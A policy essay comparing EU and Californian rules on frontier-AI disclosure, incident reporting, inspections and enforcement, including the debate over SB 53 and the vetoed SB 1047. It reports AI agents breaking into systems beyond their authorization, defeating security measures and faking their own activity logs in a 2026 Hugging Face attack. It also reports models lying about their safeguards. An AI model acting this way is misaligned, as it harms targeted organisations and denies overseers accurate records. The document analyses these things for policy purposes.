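The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the brief duties of Article 55 into detailed commitments. Independent experts wrote the Code, which is voluntary, and a company can sign it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

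A signatory writes a safety and security framework and gives it to the AI Office. Before placing a model on the market, it must also send the office a Model Report. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that analyzed the Code, says this report describes the model, the company's assessment of the model's systemic risks, and the measures the company took against them. The security commitments cover threats from insiders as well as outside hackers, and extend to the weights of unreleased models. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

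The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

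The law firm BCLP confirms the two shortest deadlines. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start a deadline running, so a company can't wait for proof.

The five-day category goes beyond the Act's list of harms. It covers the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured and the thieves have not yet used the model. It could also cover some events that would otherwise count as near misses, such as an agent that breaks into another company's network and leaves without doing damage. But providers still don't have to file an incident report for a dangerous failure that involves neither a breach nor any of the listed harms. The law firm Latham & Watkins complains that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway, and much of the argument will presumably be over what counts as "serious".

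The reports are much fuller than the "short and plain statement" that the American laws require. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, they contain a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and an analysis of the root cause. The developer must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents by following news reports, research and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a way to report problems. The state acts do little about developers that have less to report because they never look for incidents.

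### Signatories and holdouts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab 48. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. A provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with an official European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, it has to design its own procedures and persuade the AI Office that they are good enough, without knowing in advance what the office will accept. A signatory has a clearer idea of what is expected. It also gets some credit if it is fined, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

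A company that has not signed the Code might still face a lighter duty to report incidents. The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches comes from the Code, so a non-signatory whose weights were stolen could argue that the theft falls outside the Act's own definition of a serious incident. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because the AI Office could answer that stolen weights are serious harm to property, or that a company without a comparable reporting rule has not shown adequate means of compliance.

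### Powers the American states lack

The state disclosure acts do not give officials powers comparable to those the Commission has over general-purpose models, although attorneys general may be able to investigate under other laws.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the provider "shall supply" the information. As in legal discovery, someone other than the company chooses the questions, so the AI Office could ask for the raw results behind a reassuring summary. Unlike in a deposition, nobody has to answer under oath, and the company's lawyers may reply on its behalf.

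The European Union's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024) also lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this as the next step when a company's answers are insufficient. If the evaluation reveals problems, the Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Testing lets the office check a claim such as "our model refuses to help with bioweapons" without relying on the company's word, but it is much less useful for finding out what managers knew in the past.

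*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include intentional or negligent violations, ignoring a request, giving an incomplete or misleading answer, and denying access for an evaluation. The maximum rises with the size of the company, unlike the fixed sums in the state laws. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

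*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to add physical inspections. It covers AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, which would normally include a chatbot like ChatGPT. When inspecting the developer of such a system, AI Office officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can also order a company to keep documents.

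These inspection powers apply to the duties on AI systems, and the amendment does not extend them to Articles 53 and 55. They are also limited in practice because American AI developers keep most of their staff and documents in places European inspectors can't enter.

The office is small for the job. In the months before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a new tool that lets whistleblowers contact the office confidentially. The tool may be the most valuable addition, because officials can only ask for a document if they have some idea that it exists.

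### The first requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on providers to cooperate voluntarily. In March, an official told Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, even the training summary, which was already mandatory.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of the powers taking effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, which looks too late because Borak (2026), of MLex, was already reporting the requests on August 26.

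Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, which is probably right even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company need not answer a "simple request" about one of its AI systems under the 2026 amendment, but Article 91 has no such voluntary version for models.

A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq's account is right, the widely reported figure of 30 is a poor guide to how many developers had to answer questions about catastrophic risks.

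The Commission has also not named the recipients, so it is unclear which of the leading developers were among them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Dialogue is faster and may well produce franker answers, but Article 101's fine for misleading answers appears to apply only to formal requests, so a company that cooperates informally may risk less if it leaves something out.

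The Commission was reviewing the replies by October 11, according to Arab 48, which noted that a request alone does not establish a violation.

### More for the regulator, less for the public

California requires large developers to publish their safety framework and risk summaries on their websites, though companies can redact them. The European documents are fuller, but they go to the AI Office, and Article 78 of the Act imposes confidentiality on what the office obtains. Researchers in Europe may therefore learn more about a model's dangers from what a company publishes under California law than from what EU law requires it to publish.

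Even a fine might not make much information public. When the AI Office penalizes a company over an AI system, it must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision. For violations of the model duties, Article 101 requires only that information about fines go to the board of member states. If a developer's reply to Brussels contained findings like those Rodgman wrote up inside Reynolds, the Commission could act on them years before any lawsuit, but the public might never read them.

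## The case that disclosure produces evidence before harm

Supporters of California's law know that it gives officials less power than the EU's AI Office has. They defend it mainly as a way to gather evidence. They want developers to publish much of what they know about their models before legislators decide on stricter rules.

### A way out of the evidence dilemma

The argument comes from the working group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote its report, began with the evidence dilemma, in which early action may be useless and late action may fail. They recommended policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. Legislators can use this evidence to act sooner if the risks turn out to be large, or to avoid burdening the industry needlessly if they turn out to be small.

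They called their approach "trust but verify". Government relies on developers' expertise about their own models, and independent people check what the developers claim.

Bommasani and colleagues also rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, and tests and simulations can support predictions about AI too. But developers run many of those tests themselves, and in 2024 they published little about them. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, 14 major developers averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for their models' effects after release.

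The best support for the argument is what companies have published. In its final report in June 2025, the working group concluded that evidence about weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its March draft, and it took much of that evidence from the companies' own documents. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic said it had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies gave these warnings before any catastrophe, which is what supporters hope disclosure laws will achieve. But the warnings were voluntary, and without a law the companies could stop giving them.

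The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, restated the case a year after the bill passed, in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, citing models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed outside databases without authorization. They present SB 53 as an experiment whose results can inform later policy, including federal policy.

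The Carnegie report is not independent confirmation of the California one. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one. Singer had also co-written *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which praised the law soon after Newsom signed it and called it a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. The Carnegie report discloses that Michael Chen has since moved to Cal OES, which receives developers' reports under the law. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic and Dean Ball, one of the project's advisers, to OpenAI, and both companies file such reports. The Carnegie report says all three finished their work on it before moving, and their new jobs don't make its argument wrong.

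### Lessons from other industries

Bommasani and colleagues also argue from history, and some of their cases help them more than others.

In the tobacco case, the paper blames weak early regulation as well as concealment. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking may be hazardous to health. The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. According to the paper, a warning based on what the companies knew would have changed more smokers' behavior. Perhaps it would have, but better evidence doesn't guarantee a better rule if the industry lobbies hard enough. The Surgeon General had published his findings on lung cancer two years before the 1966 rule, and the government still settled for one line.

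The oil industry is a closer parallel to AI, because the danger it knew about was still a forecast. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with some success. A Stanford engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Yet six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

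A disclosure law might have given legislators that briefing decades before anyone sued. It is hard to say how much this would have changed, because academic scientists were making similar projections and the company papers would mostly have shown that the industry agreed. Disclosure could matter more for AI, since outside researchers can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

The working group's success stories mostly involve safety standards rather than disclosure requirements. The United States made seat belts compulsory in new cars in 1968, over the industry's opposition, and the federal traffic safety agency estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. Building codes specify the maximum height of a stair. These examples show that industries can do well under strict safety standards, but SB 53 doesn't set any.

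### What supporters said in 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53. His office said in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that SB 53 would create "a level playing field" by turning voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. It also pointed out that, unlike in the EU, anyone could read the companies' disclosures.

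Wiener's office also promoted the duty to report a model's deception as a world first. In its example, a developer's routine tests catch a model lying about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work. If the lie materially increases the risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell Cal OES, even though nobody has been hurt. The release also listed "loss of model control" as reportable but did not mention that someone must first die or be injured.

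Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters. Its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". It mainly argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals, and that a shared duty would let them compete without doing so.

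Anthropic had an interest in this outcome. It said that it and many other developers already followed the practices the bill required, so the law would require little change from it but would bind any competitor that did less. Anthropic could still be right about the bill, and the worry about competition is plausible regardless of who raises it.

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project were still sponsoring the bill when it reached Newsom's desk, even though late amendments had removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. They evidently thought a weak disclosure law was better than none. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had given them good reason to think he might also veto a stronger bill.

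### How disclosure is supposed to lead to safety

Supporters expect disclosure to improve safety in five ways, and each depends on a condition that the law doesn't guarantee.

Disclosure laws make developers' voluntary promises enforceable. A developer that ignores its own framework now risks a lawsuit from the Attorney General rather than only embarrassment. But this works only if the framework's promises are specific enough to break, and the duty to comply gives a company's lawyers a reason to make them vaguer.

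Publication should also let journalists and customers compare developers' practices. Every large developer has to address the same ten topics, so readers can see which company does less. Bommasani and colleagues hope this will create a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because everyone would notice if they didn't. That requires companies to describe their tests in comparable terms, and someone whose opinion matters to them to read the results. The committee's analysts found that the documents developers publish with their models varied widely in detail, which could make some models look safer than others when they aren't. SB 53 standardizes the topics but not the tests, so one company may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "medium".

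Incident reports could reveal patterns that no single company can see. For example, methods for getting around one model's safeguards often work on other companies' models, so several apparently isolated failures may have the same cause. An office that receives every company's reports can notice this and warn the rest of the industry. It will get enough reports only if companies detect incidents, the definition covers them, and the companies file. Bommasani and colleagues warned that noncompliance is common in other fields even when reporting is mandatory. They recommended starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not bury the serious ones, then widening it as officials learned more. California started with a narrow definition, but Cal OES has no power to widen it. The public will get only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, in annual summaries starting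 in January 2027.

The ban on false statements should make all these documents more believable, but an official can't punish a lie without learning the truth from another source. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

Finally, supporters expect legislators to learn from disclosures what to require next. Bommasani and colleagues cite California's data-breach notification law, which the state has amended several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. This can happen only if useful evidence reaches legislators and they act on it.

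Something similar has begun to happen with SB 53. In September, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited revelations about apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI and about agents that defeated companies' security measures. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November, a panel of four experts recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature has yet to vote on these proposals.

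SB 53 itself probably did not supply the evidence for amending it. Advocates wanted a lower threshold because they thought the existing one was too high to catch incidents like the recent hackings. California learned what to require next, apparently from incidents that became public in other ways. Supporters can reply that having a law in place made its gaps easier to see and gave legislators something to amend, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than they promised.

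### What supporters concede

The working group took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report series. The series' February 2026 report cautioned that nobody could yet assess the effects of disclosure laws such as California's, which had been in force for about a month.

Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and say it shouldn't be the last. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

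They also say that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That describes the original idea better than the statute, which gives Cal OES no procedure for demanding the test results behind a company's summary. Bommasani and colleagues also took seriously the charge of "transparency washing", in which governments collect documents instead of changing anything. Part of their answer was that officials should have a concrete plan for analyzing disclosures and basing decisions on them.

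By autumn 2026 some of SB 53's backers were asking for independent checks on AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that approved an earlier version of SB 53 10–0, wrote a bill to register AI auditors. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," she said, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The November recommendations, which Newsom promoted, go further and would have the state set the baseline safety standards that SB 53 left to the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

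## The case that self-reporting cannot expose a developer

Everything that supporters expect from SB 53 starts with a document that a developer writes about itself. Sceptics argue that the developer will include only what it is willing to admit, whatever the law requires.

### What the company controls

Suppose a developer suspects that its newest model could help someone make a dangerous virus. A thorough test might confirm this, and the developer would then have to publish a summary of the result when it released the model. But unless its framework promises that test, the developer can skip it and have nothing to summarize. If its staff do look into the question, they can discuss it in a meeting without keeping notes. And if the model later causes trouble, the developer's own lawyers decide whether the event fits the definition of a critical safety incident. None of this requires anyone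 to lie, so the ban on false statements may never apply.

A plaintiff's lawyer can investigate choices like these. She can demand every message about the cancelled test and make the manager who cancelled it testify under oath. In 1962, a scientist at Reynolds wrote that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming", something the company would probably not have told a state agency.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of what a company leaves out when it sets the terms. OpenAI let researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had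 investigated and fixed the problem. The investigation therefore did not establish what OpenAI knew in May or how it responded, which a lawyer with discovery powers would probably have examined first.

Still, the researchers reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. A company that controls an inquiry may still disclose a good deal, though no state law required OpenAI to allow this one.

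Self-reporting is also limited because even an honest company can't report a danger it hasn't found. Bommasani and colleagues made this point about developers, and legislative analysts used it to argue for outside audits in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), their analysis of the bill for a July hearing. Legal discovery wouldn't expose such a danger either, because it turns up only what somebody already knew, but independent testers might.

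### Why disclosure laws often fail

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument that most people find the flood of information these laws produce neither comprehensible nor useful. Federal home loans in the United States, for example, come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not stop predatory lending.

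This objection is mainly about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices. It applies to published frameworks and system cards, which few customers will read, although journalists and researchers can read them on the public's behalf. It applies much less to incident reports and internal-use summaries, because officials read those as part of their job. A "short and plain statement" won't overwhelm Cal OES, but it could give the agency too little information.

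Shen and colleagues make a more specific critique, focused on training data. One of their main examples is AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. They are not hostile to disclosure, and one of the paper's ten authors, Rishi Bommasani, was a lead writer of the California report that inspired SB 53. They describe three fallacies in disclosure policy, each a gap between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it does achieve.

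The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to disclose whether their training datasets contain any personal data, but someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her data would need to query the dataset, and no current policy lets her do that. Safety reporting has the same problem. Legislators wanted early evidence of catastrophic risk, but SB 53 gives them summaries of whatever tests the developer ran and reports of incidents, most of which have already hurt someone.

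The enforcement gap arises when nobody ensures that disclosures are complete and true. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as evidence. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

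California has only a few large developers to watch under SB 53, while the FDA faces hundreds of thousands of claims. SB 53 also names the Attorney General as its enforcer, whereas AB 2013 names no enforcer. But AI developers are harder to check than food companies, because an inspector can buy a carton of juice and send it to a laboratory but can't buy a model that a developer uses only internally. The developer also holds the logs of any incident.

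Disclosing can also cost a company more than the penalty for staying silent. A developer that admits under AB 2013 to training on copyrighted books gives the copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, while the penalty for saying nothing is at most $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is much higher, at $1 million, but a deception report under that law must admit to increased catastrophic risk. Although that admission is exempt from public-records requests, it could cost the company more than the penalty if it became public.

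The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is accurate, because customers have to understand it, have a better product to switch to, and put enough pressure on the company to change its conduct in the intended way. When American law required labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried little risk. Much of this argument doesn't apply to reports to the state, since a regulator can act without an alternative product. But it can do so only if the law gives it the power, and SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES order a developer to fix a model or delay its release.

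### Safety-washing

Some critics think a weak disclosure law can be worse than none, because it lets a company look supervised when nobody has checked what it wrote. They call this safety-washing, after greenwashing, in which companies advertise environmental virtues they don't have. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute's related argument that "transparency-washing" can serve big technology companies by giving an illusion of substantive change.

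SB 53 doesn't require any office to approve a developer's safety framework or even read it. But hospital managers choosing a model might find a long framework on the developer's website, learn that California law requires it, and reasonably assume that an official has read it and found it adequate. The legal requirement can therefore lead people to trust a framework, an advantage the cigarette makers' Frank Statement didn't have.

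Mission Local reported that at a hearing in August 2026, Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had handled the bill, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If she couldn't tell, the hospital probably can't either. It would take a study of customers and officials to find out whether many people actually draw the wrong conclusion.

### The law that Newsom vetoed

The critics wanted a stronger law like SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harms, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to install safeguards. The bill would also have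 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Shutdown capability limits damage but reveals nothing. For exposing a company's conduct, other terms mattered more:

- An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, under standards set by a new state board.
- The Attorney General could have asked for unredacted copies of a developer's records.
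- The Attorney General could also have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The liability provision comes closest to the tobacco cases, because a lawsuit over an imminent threat could have led to discovery before a catastrophe. The penalties were also larger, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model and up to 30% for a repeat offense. A developer that had spent $100 million on that computing would have risked a $10 million penalty for a first offense, ten times SB 53's maximum.

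The auditors would have been a weaker check than an opposing lawyer because each developer would have hired its own auditor, who would have had some reason to keep the client happy.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that OpenAI was among the bill's opponents. Eight of California's members of Congress had also written to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence of where the technology was heading.

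His objection about size applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later. It also leaves out smaller models, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue.

### What SB 53 lost in 2025

SB 53 was never going to restore all of this. When Wiener announced that he was expanding it into a transparency bill, he ended one social media message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

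An audit requirement did return temporarily. In a July 2025 analysis, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and Wiener agreed to add a yearly independent audit. Developers would have had to give the auditor everything needed to judge whether they followed their safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to tell. The Attorney General would have received a high-level summary. The duty would have started only in 2030 because few qualified auditors existed.

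In early September Wiener narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, removing the audits and several triggers for incident reports. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry.

| | SB 53 after the July 2025 hearing | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
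| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Deception to get around controls | Reportable if it happens outside a test for it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable | Not reportable |
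| Risk assessments from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |

Of these losses, the audits matter least for 2026, since they would not have begun for another four years. The incident definitions matter more. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. It would also have had to tell the state when a model first reached a danger threshold the developer had set, which could have warned officials before any harm occurred. The sceptic's objection would still have applied, because the developer would have both set the threshold and run the test.

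### Was the veto a mistake?

After the 2026 break-ins, Wiener told Mission Local that he and his allies had been right about the risks and their critics wrong. State officials had decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and Wiener believed SB 1047 would have covered it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that with SB 1047 in place, California could have started setting up mandatory audits. Developers would also have had to take further measures against loss-of-control incidents.

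Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being right, but his claim about coverage is plausible because SB 1047's penalties extended to property damage, theft and imminent risks to public safety. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack or revealed what OpenAI knew in May. A yearly audit might have found the weakness that let the agents out, or it might have taken place months earlier and missed it.

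Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true, because the definition of an incident can't change without a new law. In her reply, she didn't address whether audits would have helped.

The supporters' best answer is that a weak law achieves more than a strong bill that the governor vetoes. SB 1047 never produced a document, while SB 53 has at least made frameworks binding and protected some of the employees who might reveal breaches of them. The narrowed bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the case for Newsom signing it as strong on paper, partly because the bill drew on the report he had commissioned and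 left out SB 1047's most controversial provision.

Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the July version. Illinois's governor accepted mandatory audits a year later, which suggests they were politically possible, but he had California's law to build on.

The supporters' answer rebuts the claim that SB 53 is worthless, but it doesn't show that a company's own report can expose the company. It would also fail if safety-washing had made officials complacent and delayed a stronger law. So far California looks more like the opposite case. After the break-ins, Newsom asked his agencies how to widen the reporting duty, and OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. But an attack on another company changed their minds, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report that attack.

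## The case that these duties cost too much or exceed the states' powers

Other opponents would object to SB 53 even if every report under it were candid. They say a developer shouldn't have to answer to several governments about the same event, that the Constitution limits what a state can make a company say or give away, and that Congress should set the rules for a national industry.

### Several deadlines for one event

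If a developer lost control of an agent in 2027 and the agent shut down a hospital's computers and injured a patient, the developer would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. It might also have to send the EU's AI Office a much fuller report within five days. The engineers who could explain the incident for these reports would be the same ones trying to stop it.

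More states may follow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's and a 15-day deadline for reports to a Utah office. The bill failed in 2026, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he will bring it back. At the same December event, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that companies would face inconsistent rules and that smaller ones would suffer most. As an example, he cited online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages but limit the data they could use to do so. That complaint is fair, but it does not concern frontier models.

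CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is close to useless for judging what SB 53 costs.

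The worry about small companies is easier to answer, because SB 53's revenue threshold spares them most of its duties. OpenAI raised this worry in 2025, when it told Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The argument has more force against stricter rules. When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring during training, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could become a "moat" against new competitors. He added that the protections might be needed anyway.

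During an emergency, a state report can be a few sentences long, and the developer can complete its account for the EU in later updates. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see the short deadlines as a benefit because they let a government respond while the emergency is still going on. The statutes address duplication by letting a state accept an equivalent federal report. This clause has no effect yet because no federal reporting system exists, and it doesn't let California accept a report written for New York.

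Opponents also say that disclosures help thieves when they explain how a company guards its model weights, and help rivals when they explain its tests. SB 53 lets companies redact such details, which protects their secrets but makes their claims harder to check.

The cost argument against the present laws is weak because they cover few companies, and those companies can write one framework that meets the strictest wording. The argument would be stronger if a dozen states adopted their own definitions of an incident, or if New York's DIGIT used its rulemaking power to set requirements that differ from other states'.

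### What a state can make a company say

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have it too. A law that dictates what somebody must say normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts have made an exception for some commercial disclosures, because otherwise requirements such as food labeling could be struck down.

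The exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. A state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has also accepted public health and safety as reasons for requiring disclosure.

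In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court read the exception narrowly. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to post that they had no license. The Court ruled against both requirements, five to four. It said the first notice described the state's services rather than the center's own, and that abortion is a controversial subject. The second notice was factual, but the Court found California's justification for it "purely hypothetical."

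That phrase matters for AI because members of Congress called the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address "hypothetical" in 2024. The break-ins of 2026 have made that objection much harder to defend for cyberattacks. For a mass-casualty weapon, the state would still rely largely on tests and forecasts as evidence.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) should worry SB 53's defenders more than any other decision. A California law required large social media companies to tell the Attorney General whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. The Ninth Circuit held that a company's answers would reveal its opinions on controversial subjects, so *Zauderer* did not apply, and that this part of the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. It rejected the state's argument that the law only asked companies to be open about policies they already had.

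### xAI's lawsuit

In the first big test for AI disclosure, xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company also argued that the law compels speech.

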